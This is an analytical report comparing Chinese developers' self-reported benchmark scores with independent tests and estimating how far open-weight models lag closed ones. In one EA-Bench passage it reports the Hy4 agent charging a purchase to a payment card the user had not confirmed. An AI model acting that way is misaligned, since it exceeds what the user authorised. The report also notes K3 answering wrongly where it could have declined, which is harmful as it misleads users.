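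Safety rules complicate comparisons between these models. When Claude Fable 5 refuses a request under its usage policy, Claude Code can pass the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. This "fallback" affected 35% of Fable 5's tasks on SWE-Marathon. K3 beat Fable 5 on that benchmark by 42 to 35, but Moonshot acknowledges that the fallback may have lowered Fable 5's score.

On Kimi Code Bench 2.0, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10 of the 80 tasks because of its safeguards against cyber misuse. If those tasks scored zero, its overall score of 64.8 means it averaged about 74 on the other 70, slightly above K3's 72.9 on all 80. The lower score is more informative for customers whose work triggers the same refusals, and the higher one for other programming work. The launch post did not give these counts, but Moonshot added them to the card, which made the comparison much easier to interpret.

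The choice of competitors also matters. Moonshot compares K3 with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai, but none from Google. On GPQA Diamond, the highest score in Moonshot's table is 94.1, while DeepSeek gives Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.3 in its V4 report. Moonshot did use Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge for another benchmark. ByteDance compares Seed2.1 only with American models, which doesn't help customers choosing between Chinese ones. DeepSeek left some cells blank for Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, saying that their services were too busy to answer its queries.

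### What would an outsider need to repeat the results?

The table compares the K3 model card with DeepSeek's V4 report and ByteDance's Seed2.0 card. A dash marks an unconfirmed item.

| What an outsider needs | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Seed2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Weights | Weights | Paid service |
| Harness for coding | Named, and mostly available to the public | Internal, with its tools described | – |
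| Prompts | Not in the card | Given for mathematics | – |
| Thinking budget | Maximum effort | Mode and token limit | – |
| Number of attempts | Given for vision tests and PostTrainBench | Full procedure for programming contests | Given for some tests |
| Time or step limits | Given for some tests | 500 steps for coding and search | – |
| Origin of competitors' scores | Given for most coding tests | Rerun on long texts; otherwise mostly unstated | Higher of official score and own test, for agentic tests |

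All three models get "partial" for evaluation method. K3 comes closest to "enough to check", and an outsider could try to reproduce many of its coding results with the listed software. DeepSeek explains its programming-contest rating in unusual detail. It had V4 write 32 solutions to each of 114 problems, then repeatedly drew ten of them in random order to simulate a contestant's submissions. But outsiders would still need the tests DeepSeek's experts wrote for judging the solutions to reproduce the rating.

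The table leaves out Tencent, Baidu, Ant, Xiaomi, Meituan and MiniMax because the evaluation settings in their latest reports are unconfirmed as of December 2026. Some of their 2025 reports do include such details. Xiaomi averaged MiMo-7B's AIME scores over 32 runs, and Meituan marked the scores it copied for its LongCat-Flash comparison. MiniMax tested M1 on only 486 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because the other 14 did not work on its computers. It listed the 14 excluded problems. Including them would have changed M1's score of 56.0% by less than two points.

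### Benchmarks that companies build themselves

Public benchmarks often don't test what a company's customers do, so many developers write their own tests. DeepSeek's largest such test compared V4-Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 3,170 everyday Chinese writing tasks, such as reports and letters. V4-Pro won 62.7% and lost 34.1%. On 2,837 creative writing tasks, it won 77.5% of the quality comparisons.

There were too many tasks for chance to explain these gaps, but the choice of tasks or the judges' taste could. DeepSeek calls the evaluation internal and does not say who the judges were. V4-Pro lost narrowly to Claude Opus 4.5 on the hardest writing prompts, but that comparison used only 196 tasks, so the result could easily be due to chance.

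In a test of answers based on web searches, DeepSeek compared V4-Pro only with its own V3.2. V4-Pro won on 28% of 956 questions, lost on 10% and tied on the rest. This is evidence that V4-Pro improved on V3.2, but it doesn't show whether a competitor's search is better.

DeepSeek collected about 200 coding tasks from more than 50 of its engineers and kept 30 for its test after checking their quality. V4-Pro passed 67% and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 70%, a difference of one task. DeepSeek did not publish the rejected tasks, so outsiders can't check whether the selection favoured either model.

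Tencent had 163 of its own experts rate the work of Hy4 preview and other models on 203 engineering tasks without knowing which model had produced it. Hy4 preview beat K3 on 104 tasks (51.2%) and lost on 83 (40.9%). Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. The result against GLM 5.3, 95 wins to 82, is even weaker evidence that Hy4 preview is better. Tencent describes its model as only "slightly ahead", and these results don't support a stronger claim.

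Tencent reports that the rate of problems in long conversations fell from 17.4% to 7.9% for its Hy3 model on an internal test. Without seeing the conversations or knowing what counted as a problem, readers can't tell what the improvement would mean for them.

A company's model does not always come first on the company's own benchmarks. K3 came second on all three in-house benchmarks named in Moonshot's launch table, behind Claude Fable 5 on coding and behind GPT-5.6 Sol on slides and visual perception. These results are more believable than first place on all three would be, though Moonshot could still have chosen tasks on which K3 was relatively strong.

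The one advantage of keeping a test secret is that its questions stay out of other developers' training data. Moonshot restricted access to its Chinese test for K2 for a similar reason, to prevent overfitting. But a company can still gradually tune its own model to a secret test that it runs repeatedly.

ByteDance has both private and published tests. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.1 Officially Released* (2026) lists four in-house benchmarks, including one on drawing floor plans from photographs and one on cultural knowledge in 11 languages. It describes each in one sentence, which is not enough detail to rebuild the test. By contrast, the Seed2.0 card cites separate papers for LPFQA, which uses questions from professional forums, and Encyclo-K, which builds questions from statements in books.

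ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* combines public and private tasks. It has 134 tasks, and agents work on each for at least 12 hours. ByteDance has released 51 of them with the evaluation software, so outsiders can run any model on those. The other 83 remain private, so ByteDance can use them to detect models that do well only on the published ones.

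## Did the published scores hold up in independent tests?

Outsiders who rerun knowledge benchmarks on DeepSeek or Moonshot models usually get close to the published scores. They often get lower scores than the published ones on tests where the model works as an agent. Much the same is true of American models. On new and private tests, however, the Chinese models trail the American ones by more than they do in the Chinese developers' tables.

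### Rerunning the same benchmark

The company Artificial Analysis tests models from many developers with its own software. The table compares its scores for Kimi K3 with those in Moonshot's model card on four benchmarks where both used the same version.

| Benchmark | Moonshot | Artificial Analysis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 93.5 | 93.5 | 0 |
| MMMU-Pro, without tools (questions with images) | 81.6 | 81 | −0.6 |
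| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5 | 46.9 | +3.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 85.0 | −3.3 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Artificial Analysis gave K3 a higher score than Moonshot did. Moonshot calls its version "HLE-Full", so the two may have used different questions.

K3's place among the leading models on Terminal-Bench depends on the harness. Moonshot used the Kimi Code harness, while Artificial Analysis probably used Terminus 2, as it did for the Claude models. K3 narrowly leads Claude Fable 5 in Moonshot's table but trails it by 3 points on Artificial Analysis' scores, where it still leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 0.4 points. Moonshot's score for K3 is roughly right, because the two K3 scores differ by only 3.3 points. That is about three tasks if Terminal-Bench 2.1 is about the same size as version 2.0, which had 89.

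DeepSeek's score for V4-Pro on GPQA Diamond also held up. DeepSeek reported 90.1%, and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, got 90%.

Comparing scores from different versions of a benchmark can suggest large errors where there are none. K3 scores 74.7 on AA-LCR, a test of long documents, in Moonshot's card and 88.7 in Artificial Analysis' current list, which uses version 1.1. Its score on τ³-Banking, a customer-service test, rose from 33.4 to 46.0 after Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the test. On a set of legal tasks, K3 has one score of 94.6%, the share of individual criteria it met, and another of 5.3%, the share of tasks in a later version on which it met every criterion without making anything up. A model that independently meets each criterion 94.6% of the time would meet all the criteria in a 50-criterion task only about 6% of the time.

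Overall ratings change too. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at release. A later Artificial Analysis page, *Kimi K3 (Max)*, gives the same model 44 because the index has become harder. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, it has moved GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench 2.1 to a list of legacy tests and added harder ones to the index. K3 solves 85.0% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 but 12.6% of version 4.0.

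Scores also depend on whether the model can use tools. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*, from DeepLearning.AI, gives two scores on Humanity's Last Exam for K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2. Artificial Analysis measured 22.3% without tools, and Moonshot reported 44.9% with them. Moonshot's own score without tools was 23.9%, only 1.6 points above the independent one, so the larger gap is not evidence of an inflated score.

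### Where outsiders place K3

Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, notes that K3 ranked third overall on the index at release, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and level with Claude Opus 4.8. That fits Moonshot's description of K3 as weaker than the two models ranked above it.

For ten of the 45 rows in its table, Moonshot copied K3's score from outside testers, including Artificial Analysis and another testing company, Vals AI. Two more rows, CritPt and AA-LCR, probably also come from Artificial Analysis. K3 comes first in three of these 12 rows (25%) and in 11 of the other 33 (33%). These shares are similar, so K3's strong position doesn't depend on Moonshot having run the tests. However, Moonshot chose which outside results to include.

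Artificial Analysis also found a weakness on a test that Moonshot's table leaves out. AA-Omniscience asks factual questions and lets the model decline to answer. K3 answered 46% correctly, up from 33% for its predecessor, K2.6. But when K3 didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining 51% of the time, up from 39% for K2.6. Artificial Analysis calls this the "hallucination rate". K3 therefore answered about 28% of all questions wrongly (51% of 54%), compared with about 26% for K2.6.

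### Agent scores drop for American models too

In late 2025 CAISI tested K2 Thinking alongside three American and three DeepSeek models. The table compares CAISI's results with the scores the developers published at release. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repair tasks that the model works on as an agent.

| Model | GPQA Diamond: developer | GPQA Diamond: CAISI | SWE-bench Verified: developer | SWE-bench Verified: CAISI | SWE-bench difference |
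|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 84.5 | 83.8 | 71.3 | 56.2 | −15.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 80.1 | 79.3 | 66.0 | 54.8 | −11.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 57.6 | 44.6 | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5 | 72.6 | 49.2 | 25.4 | −23.8 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 86.9 | 74.9 | 63.0 | −11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79.6 | 78.8 | 72.5 | 66.7 | −5.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 80.1 | 71.2 | 62.4 | 42.6 | −19.8 |

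On GPQA Diamond, CAISI's scores were within 1.2 points of the developer's for six of the seven models. The exception was gpt-oss, an American model from OpenAI, and reasoning effort may explain the gap. OpenAI's score of 80.1 was at high effort, and its score at medium effort was 73.1.

On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI's scores are lower than the published ones for every model. The average difference is 15.8 points for the four Chinese models and 12.5 for the three American ones. Much of the gap between the two averages comes from the first R1, without which the Chinese average is 13.1. DeepSeek had tested that model with a procedure that leads a model through fixed steps, which suits a model with little training as an agent.

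CAISI says its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, harness and token budgets. Since the table shows gaps for American models as well as Chinese ones, different settings are a better explanation than exaggeration by Moonshot and DeepSeek. Different settings can also raise a score. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, CAISI gave K2 Thinking 89.3%, nearly five points more than Moonshot had.

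### V4-Pro on tests that DeepSeek did not choose

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April on nine benchmarks it had chosen before seeing any results. Two were held out, meaning their questions were not public. One was part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and the other was CAISI's own PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language.

| Benchmark | Held out? | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
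|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | No | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | No | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | No | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | No | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | No | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| SWE-bench Verified | No | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | No | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Yes | 44% | 60% | 78% |
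| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Yes | 46% | 63% | 79% |

V4-Pro scored about the same as Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics but 14 to 17 points lower on the last three tests. In DeepSeek's own results, V4-Pro matched American models that were about two months old, but in CAISI's results it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

To combine the nine tests, CAISI adapted a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

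*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, weighting five subject areas equally. It then converts θ to a scale on which every 400 additional points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4-Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

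A single ability score doesn't show how uneven the results are. It also gives one fifth of the weight to three closely related mathematics contests and another fifth to a single hacking benchmark. Another reasonable set of tests could shift V4-Pro's placement by months.

CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China, so its choices deserve scrutiny. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, which is good protection against picking ones that make DeepSeek look bad. It also published a result in DeepSeek's favour, finding that V4-Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's 2025 evaluation had found DeepSeek's models behind on both cost and performance.

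Moonshot's models show the same unevenness. In CAISI's tests, K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on the SMT mathematics contest, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%, but 40.0% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, where GPT-5 scored 73.5%. K3 did relatively badly on ExploitBench, which has 41 real security flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In the joint British and American test of July 2026, CAISI reported scores of 32% for K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the most capable American models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

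### Private tests show a longer lag

*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis by the developers of the WeirdML benchmark, compares public and private tests across 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it sets score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and counts the months between the first closed model to pass each threshold and the first open-weight model to do so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

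Across about 110 such measurements, the lag was 8 to 10 months on the eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on the nine public ones. An analysis of Chinese models alone gave nearly the same results from mid-2024 on.

The data have several weaknesses. Many of the older scores are self-reported. Some benchmarks omit important models, so Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether the first model listed as passing a threshold was plausibly the first to do so, and the researchers overruled it in some cases. OpenAI also had access to the private FrontierMath test, and the private ARC puzzles pass through closed developers' servers during testing. Both could have helped closed models and made the lag on private tests look longer.

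### Office tasks with faulty instructions

*EA-Bench* (Xu, Wan and Zhao, 2026) tested how well agents cope with user instructions that are incomplete, contradictory or partly irrelevant. It is the best independent evidence here on large companies' models because it covers Tencent's Hy4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro as well as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The researchers took 63 tasks from three existing benchmarks of office work and wrote 169 faulty versions of them. AI models and then human experts screened the candidate versions for realism. An agent could ask a simulated user, played by GPT-5.5, for missing facts. The table shows the share of tasks that each model passed on the easier of two tracks, which has 33 tasks with complete instructions and 114 faulty versions.

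| Model | Complete instructions | Faulty instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Astra (OpenAI) | 88% | 81% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 100% | 71% |
| Hy4 (Tencent) | 97% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 82% | 64% |
| Qwen3.8 Max (Alibaba) | 85% | 60% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro (ByteDance) | 82% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 67% | 57% |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 67% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55% | 44% |

These results mostly fit the developers' own claims. Tencent describes the Hy4 preview as only slightly ahead of K3, and the two tied here, each passing 81 of the 114 faulty versions. ByteDance's own table puts Seed 2.1 Pro a little behind GPT-5.5, as these results do. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the exception. DeepSeek compares it with the leading closed models, but it came last here, behind Google's small Flash model. It left out required steps in 21 of its failures, while no other model did so more than three times.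 The fault could come from V4-Pro itself or from the way the researchers connected to it.

K3 and Hy4 passed almost every task when the instructions were complete, but their scores fell by more than 25 points when the instructions were incomplete, while Astra's fell by 7. Training on tasks much like the original benchmarks could produce that pattern, as could a habit of guessing instead of asking. In one task, Hy4 charged a purchase to a payment card the user had not confirmed. The researchers also counted the successes that rested on facts the agent had actually obtained. Their scores for each type of fault imply about 60 such successes for K3, out of 81, and about 68 for Hy4.

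The gaps between models ranked next to each other are small for a test of this size. K3 leads GPT-5.5 by eight faulty versions out of 114, which could easily be chance, especially since many versions share the same underlying task.

The harder track is less useful. With faulty instructions, Astra passed nine of 55 attempts and no other model passed more than one. The data also seems to contain an error. K3, V4-Pro, Hy4, Qwen3.8 Max and GLM-5.3 all have the same average number of tool calls at three levels of missing information (56.9, 21.5 and 17.0). Five different models are very unlikely to match to one decimal place at all three levels. Xu and colleagues plan to release their data and code once a journal or conference accepts the paper, which would let others find the cause.

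### Kimi plays Risk

In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents*, Ekne (2026) had four models play the board game Risk against each other. A player won by holding 65% of the territories. Each model had 90 seconds to plan a turn and 90 seconds to carry it out. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 20 of the 32 games, GPT-5.1 won 6, Claude Opus 4.7 won 4 and Kimi K2.6 won 2.

Gemini's lead is far too large to be luck, but K2.6's last place could be, because the three losing models had only 12 wins between them. If those three were equally good, K2.6 would still get two or fewer of the 12 wins about 18% of the time.

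Ekne then had each model plan while the same small model, Gemini 3 Flash, made the moves. In 32 new games, Claude won 10, Gemini and GPT-5.5 won 8 each, and K2.6 won 6, differences that could easily be due to chance. K2.6 may therefore plan about as well as the others and lose because it is slower or worse at turning a plan into valid moves. But 32 games are too few to rule out a moderate difference in planning.

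In three further contests of 16 games each, K2.6 did about as well as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and somewhat worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is 10 to 13 months older than K2.6. Ekne warns against treating this as an exact measure of how far K2.6 lags. GPT-5.1 beat OpenAI's newer models under the same rules, so a model from any country can outscore its predecessor on benchmarks and still lose to it in a timed game.

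### What could explain the gaps?

Contamination would raise scores on public tests but not on private ones, which is the pattern V4-Pro showed. But V4-Pro and K2 Thinking also did badly on hacking tasks that were not held out, so the use of held-out tests can't explain every gap.

Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for contamination more directly by giving models the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, and asking for the rest. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing part exactly for 54.6% of the questions, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B for 3.8%. Qwen's rate fell to zero on questions that appeared after its release. This contrast is strong evidence that Qwen's training data included the benchmark. Comparable results for the nine companies' current models are unconfirmed as of December 2026. Of the companies' data sections compared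 earlier, only Meituan's describes a contamination check.

**Tuning to the benchmark.** A developer can train a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark without using its questions. *How far behind are open models* gives a mixture of this and poor filtering of benchmark data as a likely explanation. It also speculates that open models probably lag even further in real work, because closed developers have more business customers to learn from.

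However, the public and private tests also differ in what they measure and how hard they are. All three benchmarks that the analysis classes as "reasoning" are private, so a long lag on private tests could partly be a long lag on reasoning puzzles. The public tests are also often too easy to separate strong models. In CAISI's mathematics contests, every model scored at least 90%, which leaves little room for a gap.

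A test with public and private questions of the same kind would give clearer evidence. ByteDance's EdgeBench is designed this way. If Chinese models did worse than American ones only on the private questions, contamination or tuning would be the likely cause.

**Different settings** explain most of the shortfall on SWE-bench Verified, since American models fall short by about as much. They may also explain some of V4-Pro's results elsewhere. CAISI gave each model a fixed token budget, and DeepSeek's own staff complained that V4-Pro reasons too much, so it may have run out of tokens more often. As a precaution, SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* matched outside testers' rules whenever it put their results and its own on the same chart.

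Settings can affect a score more than the choice of model does. On Artificial Analysis' index, K3 scores 44 at its maximum reasoning effort but 17 at its low setting, which is below the median of 23 for large open-weight models. Artificial Analysis may have revised the index slightly between the two tests, but that would hardly explain a 27-point gap.

Anyone can offer an open-weight model as a service, and some hosts run it badly. The mistakes in DeepSeek's example code for V3.2-Exp and in K2's chat template show how easily this happens. In September 2025 Moonshot began publishing tests of other companies that host K2, after noticing large differences in how reliably their versions used tools.

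This problem affects private tests most. Testers who don't want the developer to see their questions often send them to an outside host that promises to keep no data. *How far behind are open models* reports that METR, Epoch AI and the WeirdML researchers all do this. A bad host would make Chinese models look weaker on these tests, where their lag is longest.

Hosting problems are unlikely to explain CAISI's results for V4-Pro. CAISI ran the model on cloud chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked its installation by reproducing the GPQA Diamond score. That check would miss a fault that affects only long tasks with tools, but CAISI also preserved the model's earlier reasoning, and losing that reasoning is a common cause of such faults.

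### How far behind are the Chinese models?

Most researchers express the gap between open-weight and closed models in months, counted from when the best closed model reached the open-weight model's current score.

CAISI put V4-Pro 8 months behind, while *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Artificial Analysis index, put it 2.2 months behind. Both sets of tests cover coding and science, but CAISI's gives more weight to hacking and includes held-out tasks.

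*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's newest model, on an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released the weights. The lag at release had been 95 days for K3 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1. By 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days because the model had not improved since its release. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

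Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) bases its estimate on the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long people need for them. Closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones can, and their task length doubles every 5.5 months. The lag is therefore

5.5 × log₂ 1.74 ≈ 4.4 months.

Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months in 2026 on an index that merges many benchmarks. Its other estimate, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is six to seven months for cyber tasks alone, where the best open-weight model is Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

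| Source | Model | Type of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Nine benchmarks, two held out | About 8 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis index for comparisons over time | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | Many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
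| Mozilla | Best open-weight models | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Best open-weight models | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Best open-weight models | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The estimates of the lag range from two to six months when based mainly on broad indexes and public tests, and from six to ten months when based on private or cybersecurity tests. The shorter lag is probably the better guide for choosing a model for ordinary coding or science questions, but it is safer to assume the longer one for unfamiliar or long tasks.

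The sources also disagree about the trend. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the lag shrank from nearly 10 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months in 2026. *How far behind are open models* finds that it was shortest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since. V3 and R1 came out less than a month apart, so the apparent trend depends heavily on which model is the starting point. Raschka points out that closed developers may reach a given score before they release a model, in which case all these figures are too low.

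### Do large companies' scores hold up better?

The published evidence covers startups much better than large companies. CAISI has evaluated models from the startups DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (GLM-5.2). It has focused on the strongest Chinese models at the time, so the large companies may be missing because their models ranked lower, not because of their size.

The next table lists independent results by company. It leaves out Baidu, Ant, Xiaomi, Meituan and MiniMax because no independent scores corresponding to their self-reported ones had been confirmed as of December 2026. Some probably exist, since Artificial Analysis covers hundreds of open-weight models. A dash marks any other unconfirmed item.

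| Company | Developer's score against an outsider's on the same benchmark | New or private tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | – | Hy4: EA-Bench |
| ByteDance | – | Seed 2.1 Pro: EA-Bench |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro on GPQA Diamond: 90.1 against 90 | V4-Pro: CAISI's held-out tests, EA-Bench |
| Moonshot | K3 on GPQA Diamond: 93.5 against 93.5; on Terminal-Bench 2.1: 88.3 against 85.0 | K3: cyber tests, EA-Bench; K2.6: Risk |

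EA-Bench is the only one of these tests that includes models from both the technology giants and the startups, and the two groups' scores overlap. When given faulty instructions, Hy4 and K3 both scored 71%, Seed 2.1 Pro scored 59% and V4-Pro scored 44%. Two models from each group are too few to compare the groups, and EA-Bench can't show whether a company inflated its scores, because none of the companies had published results on it.

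To find out, a tester would have to run the same public and private benchmarks on several models from each group, with the same harness and budget. This is practical for Hy4, LongCat-Flash and MiMo-V2-Flash because their weights are open, so the tester can keep the private questions on its own computers. Seed 2.1 Pro is harder to test this way because ByteDance offers it only as a service. Every question goes to ByteDance's servers and may not stay private.

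## Why do some large companies publish more than startups?

Large companies publish slightly more than startups about training data, but not about most other topics. Four large companies and one startup are known to have disclosed what share of a training mixture at least one type of data made up. Startups gave the fullest accounts of compute, failures and safety. DeepSeek published the GPU-hours used to train V3 in December 2024. In 2025, Moonshot explained K2's exploding attention logits, and both companies published safety tests that outsiders could repeat.

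The startups' lead in disclosure shrank in 2026. DeepSeek left GPU-hours and safety results out of its V4 report, and Moonshot did not disclose K3's token count or chips. Tencent published a safety card for Hy4 that year, though apparently no full technical report. The evidence that these two startups disclosed less is stronger than the evidence that the large companies disclosed more.

That leaves unexplained why a food delivery company, a payment service and a phone maker publish long reports on training language models, and why startups that had published so much began to disclose less.

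### Five possible reasons

**Income from other businesses** may make secrecy less valuable. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, Luong (2026) explains that leading American developers guard their methods because their advantage depends on training know-how, infrastructure and the composition of their data. These are the main subjects of a technical report. Meituan's advantage lies in its couriers and restaurants, so a rival that copied LongCat would do Meituan little harm. If this is the main reason large companies publish more, they should be open about their best models and should have been open from the start.

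**Late entrants** may publish to win users and researchers. Luong argues that a popular open model quickly makes a new company known, which helps it attract talent, capital and customers. Her examples are Moonshot and MiniMax, but the argument also fits Xiaomi and Meituan, which were new to the field when they published their 2025 reports. *Eight Days in China*, White's account of visiting Chinese developers in April 2026, also describes openness as a way to recruit and build credibility. White works for the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, and he names few of the people he spoke to. If companies publish mainly for publicity, they are likely to publish less once they are well known.

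**Cloud sellers** can earn money from a model they give away, because many users will rent computers to run it. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) gives the example of Alibaba. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the basis for its main language model, which may bring Alibaba's cloud service more customers in Southeast Asia. But Meituan and Xiaomi have published some of the fullest reports, and neither is a major cloud seller. If the cloud motive explained disclosure, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, which all sell cloud computing, should be more open than those two. The motive also explains open weights better than reports, since a customer can run a model without knowing how many tokens the developer trained it on.

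Ant has a more specific reason to publish. If it can show that training works on cheaper chips, partners and investors have less reason to fear that export controls will hold the company back. This motive would explain why Ant published chip prices and described its trouble moving training between platforms, but not why it left out the chips' names, which would have made the demonstration more convincing. It also can't explain any other company's openness.

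Startups that sell access to their models have more to lose from publishing than large companies do. An engineer at Z.ai, another Chinese startup, told White that the company's commercial team was quietly pushing back on how much his team released. If lost sales are the main worry, startups would be expected to publish less as their sales grow, and any company would be expected to disclose less about the products that earn it the most.

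### Liang Wenfeng's case for openness

The most detailed explanation from a developer comes from DeepSeek's founder, who spoke to investors for almost four hours in May 2026. A transcript leaked in July. 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) warns that software produced the transcript from a recording, that names and numbers may be wrong, and that DeepSeek has not confirmed it. But *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for the transcript.

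Liang argued that open weights cost DeepSeek no revenue because it charges modest prices. Suppose DeepSeek spends *c* to generate a certain amount of text and charges *m* × *c* for it. A competitor running the same weights at a cost of *k* × *c* can undercut DeepSeek only if

*k* < *m*.

Liang estimated that DeepSeek's profit was about six times its cost and that a competitor's cost was perhaps 20 times DeepSeek's, so the competitor would lose money at DeepSeek's prices. A company that wanted a hundredfold profit would struggle, because others could host its model for much less than it charged.

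The sixfold figure is plausible. Liang said that DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of its servers in ten months. A server that lasts five years would then bring in six times its purchase price, before electricity and other costs. The figure also fits an analysis that DeepSeek published in February 2025, described in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. DeepSeek calculated a daily income from R1 of $562,027, about 6.5 times cost, for a profit of 545%. It presented that income as theoretical, since much of its traffic was free or discounted.

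Liang's argument is weakest on competitors' costs. Elsewhere in the talk he said Alibaba's or Tencent's costs would be "several times" DeepSeek's, which is much less than 20 times. If their costs were four times DeepSeek's, either company could undercut a sixfold price.

His argument is also about weights, whereas a technical report can show competitors how to run a model more cheaply, which lowers *k*. *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出* (刘, 2026) reports Liang's answer that matching DeepSeek's costs takes a lot of work, which not every company is willing or able to organise. According to 机构调研记's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), he reasoned that small startups may lack the resources and the will to do frontier research, while large companies have the resources but struggle to organise themselves. Liang called openness the "sweet point" for a company of DeepSeek's size. If he is right, medium-sized developers should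 be more open than either large companies or small startups.

He also sees openness as a way to keep staff. He explained why DeepSeek favours open source in a July 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates. According to UTS's *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?*, he called open source "more of a cultural behaviour than a business one" and said that technical people find it rewarding when others follow their work. Fortune (2025) quotes his view that a closed model would not stop competitors from catching up, so DeepSeek's real protection is its team.

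Liang stressed the commercial case for openness more in 2026 than in 2024, perhaps because his audience had changed. Investors wanted to hear that openness would not cost them money, whereas researchers reading an interview might care more about recognition. He may be sincere about both the commercial benefits and the recognition. There is no confirmed explanation as full as his from Moonshot's Yang Zhilin, Xiaomi's MiMo team leader Luo Fuli, or the teams at Ant and Meituan, so their motives have to be inferred mostly from what their companies do.

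### ByteDance shares its tools but not its best models

ByteDance sells access to its main Seed models without releasing their weights, even though it has a very large income from advertising and other businesses and also sells cloud computing. So neither a large income from other businesses nor a cloud business is enough to make a company open.

ByteDance does publish a lot of research. White reports that its Seed team had 25 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. ByteDance also created and maintains verl, a free program for reinforcement learning that Alibaba's Qwen team uses. It developed the training method DAPO with Tsinghua University and released it in enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

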